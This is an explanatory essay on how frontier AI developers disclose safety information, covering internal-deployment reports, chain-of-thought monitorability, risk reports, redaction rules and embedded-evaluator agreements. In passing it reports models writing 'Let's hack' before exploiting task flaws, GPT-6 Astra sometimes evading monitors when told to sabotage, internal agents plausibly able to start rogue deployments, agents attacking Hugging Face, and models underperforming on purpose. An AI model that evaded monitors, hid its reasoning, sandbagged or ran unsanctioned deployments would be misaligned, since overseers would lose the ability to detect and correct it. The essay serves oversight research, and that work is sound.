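Belfield argues that the burden would be small, because companies already hold all this information and the paperwork would cost a tiny fraction of a training run. That is convincing for the paperwork, but a company may lose more from what its competitors learn.

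### Models in use inside the company

A report issued at release can also come too late, because the developer may already have used the model for important work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that developers use for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, writing training data and maintaining the systems that run other models. If such a model were misaligned or compromised, it could manipulate safety research, put hidden weaknesses into code or corrupt its successors' training data.

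A company may never write a system card for a model it keeps internal, and the card for a released model is likely to focus on outside use. Even a section on internal use would probably cover only the work that went into that release, and could omit continuing research or the use of one model to evaluate another. Developers also keep retraining and modifying internal systems, so there may be no single moment comparable to a public launch.

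*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies prepare system cards before they use a model internally and share them with at least selected government bodies and the staff allowed to use the model. Companies would also show these readers the rules on who may use the model and how.

Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports that don't depend on any model's launch. They want a company to report whenever its internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The reports would cover four subjects:

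- Capabilities: how the internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests relevant to AI research, and how much of the company's internal computing they use.
- Usage: which tasks they perform, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: which safeguards are in place and how hard the company has tried to defeat them.
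- Governance: who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and what it will do if it sees worrying behavior.

The public would get a summary, and trusted evaluators or regulators would get the details. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies already publish some of this voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely. But some disclosures could do harm. News that one company had shifted much of its computing to internal research might push competitors to do the same, so Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures confidential if even a summary would reveal too much.

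OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models released externally. It applies them to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

The biggest difficulty is verification, because outsiders can try a public model themselves but have to rely on a company's own account of an internal one. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks, but they think a written record would discourage this because regulators could use it later.

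METR has shown that an outside check is possible. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This is much stronger evidence than a company's description of itself, but the assessment covered a single month and depended on the companies' willingness to take part.

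### Monitorability as a reported result

METR studied what companies' agents can do and how well the companies monitor them. A common way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading it offers a rare chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. Today's models are usually designed so that sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through written text, and they often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

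Developers could easily lose this view of a model's reasoning. If they train a model to produce reasoning that looks good, the written reasoning may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. They could also adopt designs that do more of the reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers create credible tests of monitorability, run them periodically, and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards. They also recommend that developers consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. A company that released a model with a less readable design would explain that choice in the card. These recommendations come from individual researchers, many of them employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and include no penalty. Each company would judge how much loss of monitorability is acceptable,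 while some researchers want to go much further and set joint limits on less monitorable designs.

The proposals did not recommend that companies show users the full chain of thought. If customers could read it, companies would be under pressure to train models to make their reasoning look harmless. That training could destroy the visibility into the models' reasoning that the tests are supposed to track.

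There is no agreed way to measure monitorability. Testers can change part of the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the text may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. Testers can also give a model opportunities to misbehave in a simulated task and count how often a monitor catches it, which is closer to what overseers need to know. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easier method, in which another AI model judges whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* presents 13 tests in 24 simulated environments. It notes that few other tests exist and that methods vary. Until developers use the same tests, scores will mostly be useful for comparing successive models from the same company.

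OpenAI made that comparison publicly when it reported the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. In March 2026, it had described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text.

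The overview says only that monitorability "has decreased". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the full system card, which calls the decrease "substantial". A rule that required companies to disclose only the direction of change would have let OpenAI leave out that word.

### Risk reports and safety cases

If a model becomes harder to monitor, readers should change how much they trust its other results, but they can't tell from a list of scores how one finding affects another. Risk reports and safety cases both require the company to explain its reasoning.

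A risk report covers a company's models together and estimates the danger that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic published its first under the current version of its policy in February 2026. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a new report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, along with internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic decides between reports that it has such an internal model, it will publish a separate analysis within 30 days of that decision.

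Anthropic's report must describe the threats, evidence and safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which the company departed from the safeguards described in its previous report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are already dangerous, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. Separately, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and reports whether it has met them, although GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

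Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review of these reports, but its policy requires a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leadership decides whether both conditions apply. According to the company's log of policy changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has also been able to request a review since April 2026.

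Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would be stricter. Every covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would see the unredacted version and publish a review. The public version would have to include enough information for readers to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as they would if they had all the company's information. Anthropic was asking lawmakers to require more outside review than its own policy guaranteed.

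*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case has a narrower purpose than a risk report, which can also conclude that the danger is high.

For instance, a company might claim that an internal model won't secretly sabotage the company's research, arguing that the model lacks the skill, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that the model shows no inclination to try. If tests then showed that the model could underperform on purpose without detection, the evidence that it lacks the skill would be weaker. If it could also evade monitors, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did, the argument about monitoring would be weaker too, and the company would have to rely more on evidence about the model's inclinations.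 A system card might report these results many pages apart, while a safety case has to show which of the company's claims depend on them.

Publishing a safety case also gives companies a sensible reason to update a report. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that developers update their reports whenever a change invalidates the published safety case, with more detail for larger increases in risk. If little had changed, a quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the existing safety case.

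Safety cases are prone to bias because a company that wants to release a model starts with the conclusion and has a strong incentive to find its own argument persuasive. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether these arguments are adequate.

### The proposals compared

The proposals differ most in who, if anyone, checks what a company discloses.

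| Proposal | What the company discloses | When | To whom | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield, January 2025 | Plans for training, monitoring, security and testing | Before training | The public or governments, depending on sensitivity | No assigned checker; recipients can compare the items |
| *AI Behind Closed Doors*, April 2025 | A system card and rules for internal use | Before or at internal deployment | Authorised staff and selected government bodies | Those recipients can examine it |
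| Anthropic, July 2025 | Safety framework, system card and statement of compliance | Card at release or when a major capability is added | The public, with redactions | The company certifies itself; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | Monitorability results, methods and limitations | In system cards, once credible tests exist | The public | No assigned checker |
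| STREAM, August 2025 | Details of chemical and biological benchmark tests | In the model report | The public; an independent body sees dangerous details | Any reader can grade the report |
| Charnock and colleagues, April 2026 | Capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of internal models | After a significant change or every 90 days | A summary for the public; details for evaluators and regulators | Evaluators and regulators, if they get enough access |
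| Anthropic, June 2026 | Safety framework, system cards, risk reports and serious incidents | Risk reports every six months; incidents within 15 days | The public; incident reports go to a government agency | An independent evaluator and the agency |
| Anthropic's own policy, July 2026 | Company-wide risk reports | Every three to six months, with some updates within 30 days | The public, with redactions; at least 200 employees see the full version | An outside reviewer in limited circumstances |

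## What may be withheld, and who decides

Developers have two main reasons for keeping safety information from the public. One is information hazards. A report that explained exactly how a model helps make a virus could help someone who wants to make one. The other is trade secrets, because details of how a company trains, modifies or monitors its models could be valuable to a competitor.

Outsiders can check safety reasons for withholding information more easily than commercial ones. An independent biologist can judge whether a paragraph is dangerous, but the company usually knows best what a rival could use, and it also benefits from keeping bad news quiet. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an anonymous source with knowledge of past dealings with the developers said that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information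 needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Evaluators also withhold information, mainly test questions that could leak into training data. SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train a model on particular tasks. Even the Canadian post on what evaluators should share, which UK AISI describes as a case for maximum transparency, would allow evaluators to withhold datasets on weapons and hacking.

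### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* tries to draw these lines for tests of biological risk, and reflects early thinking among the Forum's member companies. Besides information hazards, the Forum worries about attention hazards, where a report alerts people to a way of doing harm that they might not have considered. It recommends that evaluators share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create either hazard.

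| Tier | Who sees the information | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; general method; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and go-betweens | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; ways of enhancing the model\* |
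| Private | Those who need it to manage the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator or a security agency | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private test datasets |

An asterisk marks information that may belong in a different tier depending on the results. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, but not if naming them would direct people to a model with an exploitable weakness.

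The public tier covers much of what STREAM calls for. It includes a sample question with the dangerous parts removed, and the scores of human participants, which the Forum thinks are unlikely to add to the risk. Information hazards are therefore a poor excuse for omitting a human baseline, as Google DeepMind did in 2025.

The Forum and STREAM differ more on elicitation. Under the Forum's tiers, the public might learn how many hours testers spent improving a model's performance and their general approach, but only trusted experts would get further details. The Forum concedes that many experts want to publish these details, but it found too little agreement to recommend doing so. A developer could satisfy both sets of rules by showing the details to an independent body that vouches for them, an arrangement STREAM accepts for dangerous information.

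Some withheld information can be released later. The Forum suggests sharing a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. SecureBio did roughly this with GPT-6.2 Astra's weak refusals, which it made public only after OpenAI had fixed them.

The most troubling part of the scheme is that the public could learn least about the most dangerous models. Some experts told the Forum that a developer claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should disclose more than usual, because others need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, however, the Forum would let researchers keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is a sensible precaution, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to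 withhold embarrassing details. The Forum's guidelines are only recommendations, and they don't name anyone to settle disputes over whether a finding is too dangerous to publish.

### What evaluators ask for

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, gives evaluators more say. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes how it applies the standard's five headings:

- Access and resources: SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report.
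- Conflicts of interest: It discloses any funding and never accepts money that depends on the results.
- Analytic autonomy: It chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. The developer sees a report beforehand and can point out confidential business information.
- Transparent methods and results: It discloses which tests it ran, with which settings, on which versions of the model and over what period.
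- Sensitive information: It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, but a developer can't remove a result because it is unfavorable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio checks the material against a reference set called BioTIER, consults experts from universities, civil society and governments, or does both, rather than leaving the developer to decide what is hazardous.

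METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. This removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

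AEF-1 can't solve this problem, because it governs evaluators and a developer can refuse to work with those who follow it. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter on embedded evaluators called on developers to give evaluators independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

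### The Hugging Face investigation

An outside investigation that summer had already shown how much an evaluator's terms matter. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine how the agents had behaved. The researchers published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

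The researchers had planned two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, the work grew to six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. Because they had so much material and so little time, they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Their report acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

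OpenAI removed some non-public information before publication. Wijk and colleagues stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings. They also praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

The redaction statement is useful evidence that OpenAI didn't remove the report's most important content. But METR and Redwood also acknowledged, to their credit, that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Readers can't detect this influence from a redaction statement, because the evaluators make the changes themselves before the company asks for anything.

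One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* also criticized the arrangement, blaming OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash.

METR and Redwood had less freedom in another project at OpenAI that summer. Between July 21 and August 11, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they had no independent right to disclose that it had. The evaluators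 said they expected more transparency in future.

That was a step back from METR's earlier practice. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato publicly listed what it had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but they can at least see what kind of evidence is missing.

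Even a report with no redactions may leave out a lot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the risk report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including a staff survey and internal tests of research ability. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the full evidence. A rule about redactions covers only what someone removes from a draft, so a company can still keep information secret by never including it or never showing it to the evaluator.

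### The negotiations over publication

METR proposed terms for developers on October 14, 2026. Under these terms, Reuters reported, developers would allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would let employees raise problems without a manager present. Prompt publication would prevent delays like the ten-week wait for the monitoring summary.

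In another proposal that month, METR described how it would look for the worst plausible behavior of a company's AI agents. Ideally, evaluators would have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. They could then design new experiments instead of just checking the company's results.

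The companies had accepted part of this in principle. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

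The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. What Reuters' sources described could still be true, since a company can exercise a lot of control by approving some reports or redacting parts of others. But the sources were anonymous, and the companies' positions were changing within days.

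The companies feared that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such restriction evidently doesn't stop one organisation from working with both.

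The fear has some basis. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believed that the attackers had obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target. Technology companies also routinely stop their contractors from sharing confidential information. A contract that Reuters saw between a developer and an evaluator barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. But a clause written to protect secrets can also cover the evidence for a safety finding.

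### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced its new arrangements on October 15, the day after METR published its terms. Evaluators at the lowest of three levels carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. Evaluators at the highest level have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's.

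METR was the only evaluator at the highest level. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

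METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and dispute the decision, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

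SecureBio started at the lowest level, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Under its own principles, SecureBio controls what it writes, but Anthropic must approve publication and so could stop readers from seeing it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

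Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison worked against the company. He said banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process, whereas six people would struggle even to read everything that employee-level access gave them. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because METR's terms remove several obstacles to reporting a problem, but its staff still have to find the problem first.

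### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, each with a different task.

A six-person team from Apollo Research is spending four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI's list of what Apollo will receive in the first stage, quoted by thezvi, includes selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behavior. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo can interview.

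METR's main task is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access the two sides agree on. It will be able to sample versions of the model saved during training, along with records of the model's actions and the alerts they triggered. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less extensive than METR's October proposal. The two had also reached a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

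Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. According to Mother Jones, Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its assessments will mainly be for OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro notes that Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks the deal looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may make models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence than a report written to inform the public.

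Apollo's agreement is the most useful of the four to compare with METR's at Anthropic, because Apollo disclosed detailed rules for publication.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems roughly as open as they are to Anthropic's risk teams, with some exclusions | Selected models, data, records and tools |
| Approval | None needed to publish | Two planned reports; OpenAI can request redactions and controls the use of staff statements |
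| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal information and some model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
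| Right to explain what is missing | METR can describe a redaction and dispute it | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Under an unusual rule on staff interviews, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the information least likely to appear in official records.

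In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It tried to indicate where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

### One unfavorable finding under both sets of terms

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests the software meant to catch a company's AI agents when they disobey instructions. The software misses 60 of 200 attempts. An engineer then tells the evaluator that managers had known about the weakness for six weeks and kept using the agents.

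Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the public would probably learn both facts. METR could publish the 30% failure rate without asking for approval. If its explanation of the failures included details of the model's architecture, Anthropic could remove them, and METR could tell readers about the removal and whether it agreed. METR could also report the six-week delay, since Anthropic can't veto findings about its practices. Legal privilege would be the most likely obstacle. If the best evidence of the delay was a memo from a company lawyer, Anthropic could keep the memo out of the report.

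Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, the public would probably learn that the software had a serious weakness. OpenAI couldn't remove the failure rate just because it looked bad, but it could argue that the rate or the testing method revealed confidential information about the monitoring system. Apollo might then have to write that the software missed a significant share of attempts and that readers couldn't check this because OpenAI had removed the evidence. Readers wouldn't know whether "significant" meant 10% or 60%.

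The delay would be harder to report. If the engineer wasn't on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing it in any depth, and the engineer might keep quiet. If they did talk, Apollo would still need either OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof. Old messages between the managers might prove the delay, but Apollo can't search OpenAI's internal chat system. If OpenAI refused to confirm the story, Apollo could reveal that refusal, but readers might never learn that managers had waited six weeks.

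An evaluator at Anthropic's lowest level of access could be in a worse position than Apollo. If Anthropic refused to approve the evaluator's report, the public might not know that there had been a finding. Anthropic's terms are more open for METR, but readers can't tell from the company's name on an evaluation which terms apply. They need to know the evaluator's level of access and whether it needed approval to publish.

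### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators and said OpenAI's would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems. The November terms don't provide that. In the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would struggle to do the job.

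The lack of informal contact limits what evaluators can find. Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. An evaluator can ask for a document only if it knows or suspects that the document exists, and it often learns this from an engineer's passing remark.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. By then OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety employees, and the three have publicly questioned its commitment to embedded evaluation. His dismissal may bias him, but he knows better than most outsiders what such researchers need.

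Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected to OpenAI's influence over the evaluators. In many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team, and it gave the four organisations very different amounts of time and access. Some vetting is reasonable when evaluators will handle valuable secrets, but a company could also use it to exclude a persistent critic.

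OpenAI defended the agreements as a first phase. It told Boise State Public Radio that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they can use an established process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving the evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for checking important safety claims.

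That is a fair defense of starting with limited projects, and the evaluators will see much that outsiders normally can't. But it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse for restricting interviews, since METR had published its proposed terms a month earlier and Anthropic had already adopted much of what METR wanted. thezvi welcomed the agreements and thought the four evaluators were good choices, but concluded that the terms didn't meet Altman's commitment. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its promises under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's September pledge.

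## The argument that a company acting alone discloses too little

Economists have a well-known argument that a company will voluntarily disclose what it knows about its product. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. They assumed that a company can stay silent but can't lie, because outsiders can check its evidence, and that everyone knows the company has the evidence. Customers will then take silence as bad news. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman whose chart shows that one model of furnace would cost less over its lifetime. A sensible buyer will wonder about any charts the salesman left out.

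Suppose every AI company has tested its model, and results can fall anywhere from 0 (very unsafe) to 1 (very safe), with all values equally likely. A company that publishes its result earns trust from customers and governments equal to that result. A silent company earns trust equal to the average result among all silent companies. If every company stayed silent, that average would be 0.5, so any company with a better result would gain by publishing. Once those companies had published, the average among the rest would be 0.25, and every company above 0.25 would gain by publishing too. This process, which economists call unraveling, would continue until only the very worst company had nothing to gain.

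Disclosure rules would be almost unnecessary if AI companies and their readers behaved this way, because readers could treat any gap in a model report as a bad result. But a gap can have an innocent explanation. Few readers of Google DeepMind's 2025 report would have guessed from the missing human baselines that the model could match experts.

### Costs and missing tests

Publishing a result usually has drawbacks for a company. Staff have to write it up, rivals may learn from it, and it may lead to bad headlines or new regulation. Let c be the total size of these drawbacks, measured in the same units as trust, so that a company with result q ends up with q − c if it publishes.

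Companies with results below some threshold t will now stay silent, and their average result will be t/2. A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. If c is 0.2, the 40% of companies with results below 0.4 stay silent. A company at 0.4 would gain 0.4 in trust by publishing but lose 0.2 in the process, leaving it with the same 0.2 it would get by staying silent. If c is 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

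Companies can also stay silent when publishing is free. Suppose only half of the companies have run the test, readers can't tell which half, and the others can't prove they haven't run it. The untested companies' models have an average safety of 0.5, like any random group. A tested company with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for an untested one.

Of 100 companies, the silent ones are the 50 untested companies, which average 0.5, and the 50t tested companies below the threshold t, which average t/2. The whole silent group averages (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t)). At the threshold, this must equal t, so t² + 2t − 1 = 0 and t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The tested companies below 0.41 and the untested companies together make up about 71% of the industry, and all of them stay silent.

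More testing increases disclosure, but by less than one might expect. If 90% of companies have run the test, those that score below about 0.24 still hide their results. At 99%, the threshold is still about 0.09.

This second problem is realistic for AI, because developers often run different tests. When a model report gives no result for a test, readers seldom know whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test. Requiring companies to disclose which tests they have run would fix this without setting any standard for the results. It would not lower the cost of publishing, but a rule that applied to every company might, since each would learn from its rivals as well as inform them. If c fell from 0.2 to 0.05 because rivals published too, the share of silent companies would fall from 40% to 10%.

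None of this proves that companies disclose too little. In the example, publishing only shifts trust from weaker companies to stronger ones, and average trust stays at 0.5. When c is 0.2, the 60% of companies that publish each pay 0.2, and that money is wasted if nobody acts on the information. To show that companies disclose too little, one has to show that disclosure benefits people in ways the company doesn't take into account.

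Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, make most of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. AI can harm people who never bought it. For example, a court may buy biased software for assessing defendants, and the defendants are the ones harmed. A major accident could affect much of society and cause more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Buyers also find it hard to judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't easily reward a safe one. The paper is about safety work in general, but its argument also applies to disclosure. A company that publishes a worrying result bears all the resulting harm to its business, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

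### Two developers and two sets of payoffs

A law that applied to a single company could fix the problems described so far. The case for a joint agreement depends on how companies' decisions affect one another.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to disclose their safety results. In these invented tables, the first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

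| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A stays silent** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B discloses, A gets 3 by disclosing too and 4 by reading B's report while staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by disclosing and 1 by staying silent too. Each therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 1 although both could have had 3 by disclosing.

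Promises alone can't fix this, because A would prefer to stay silent even if it were certain that B would disclose. A penalty for silence can fix it. With a penalty of 1.5, A gets 2.5 for staying silent when B discloses, less than the 3 it gets for disclosing. When B doesn't disclose, A gets −0.5 for staying silent, less than the 0 it gets for disclosing. Any penalty above 1 is enough if every breach is detected. If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 2.

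The second table differs only in the payoff for staying silent while the other company discloses, which is now 2. Perhaps customers have become suspicious of the only company that doesn't publish.

| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A stays silent** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to disclose if B will, but still prefers silence if B stays silent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Neither company has a reason to stop once both disclose, but if both are silent, neither wants to go first, so they can remain stuck at 1 each even though both would prefer mutual disclosure.

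If p is the probability that B will disclose, disclosure is worth 3p to A on average and silence is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should therefore disclose if p is above one half. In the first table, silence is worth 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than disclosure, so A does better by staying silent however likely B is to disclose.

Companies in the second situation need assurance rather than punishment. They could publish on the same day, or have an evaluator confirm that both reports are complete before either comes out. They could also reduce the disadvantage of going first. If better protection for trade secrets raised the payoff for disclosing alone from 0 to 0.5, A would need to be only one-third confident that B would follow.

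### Which table fits AI

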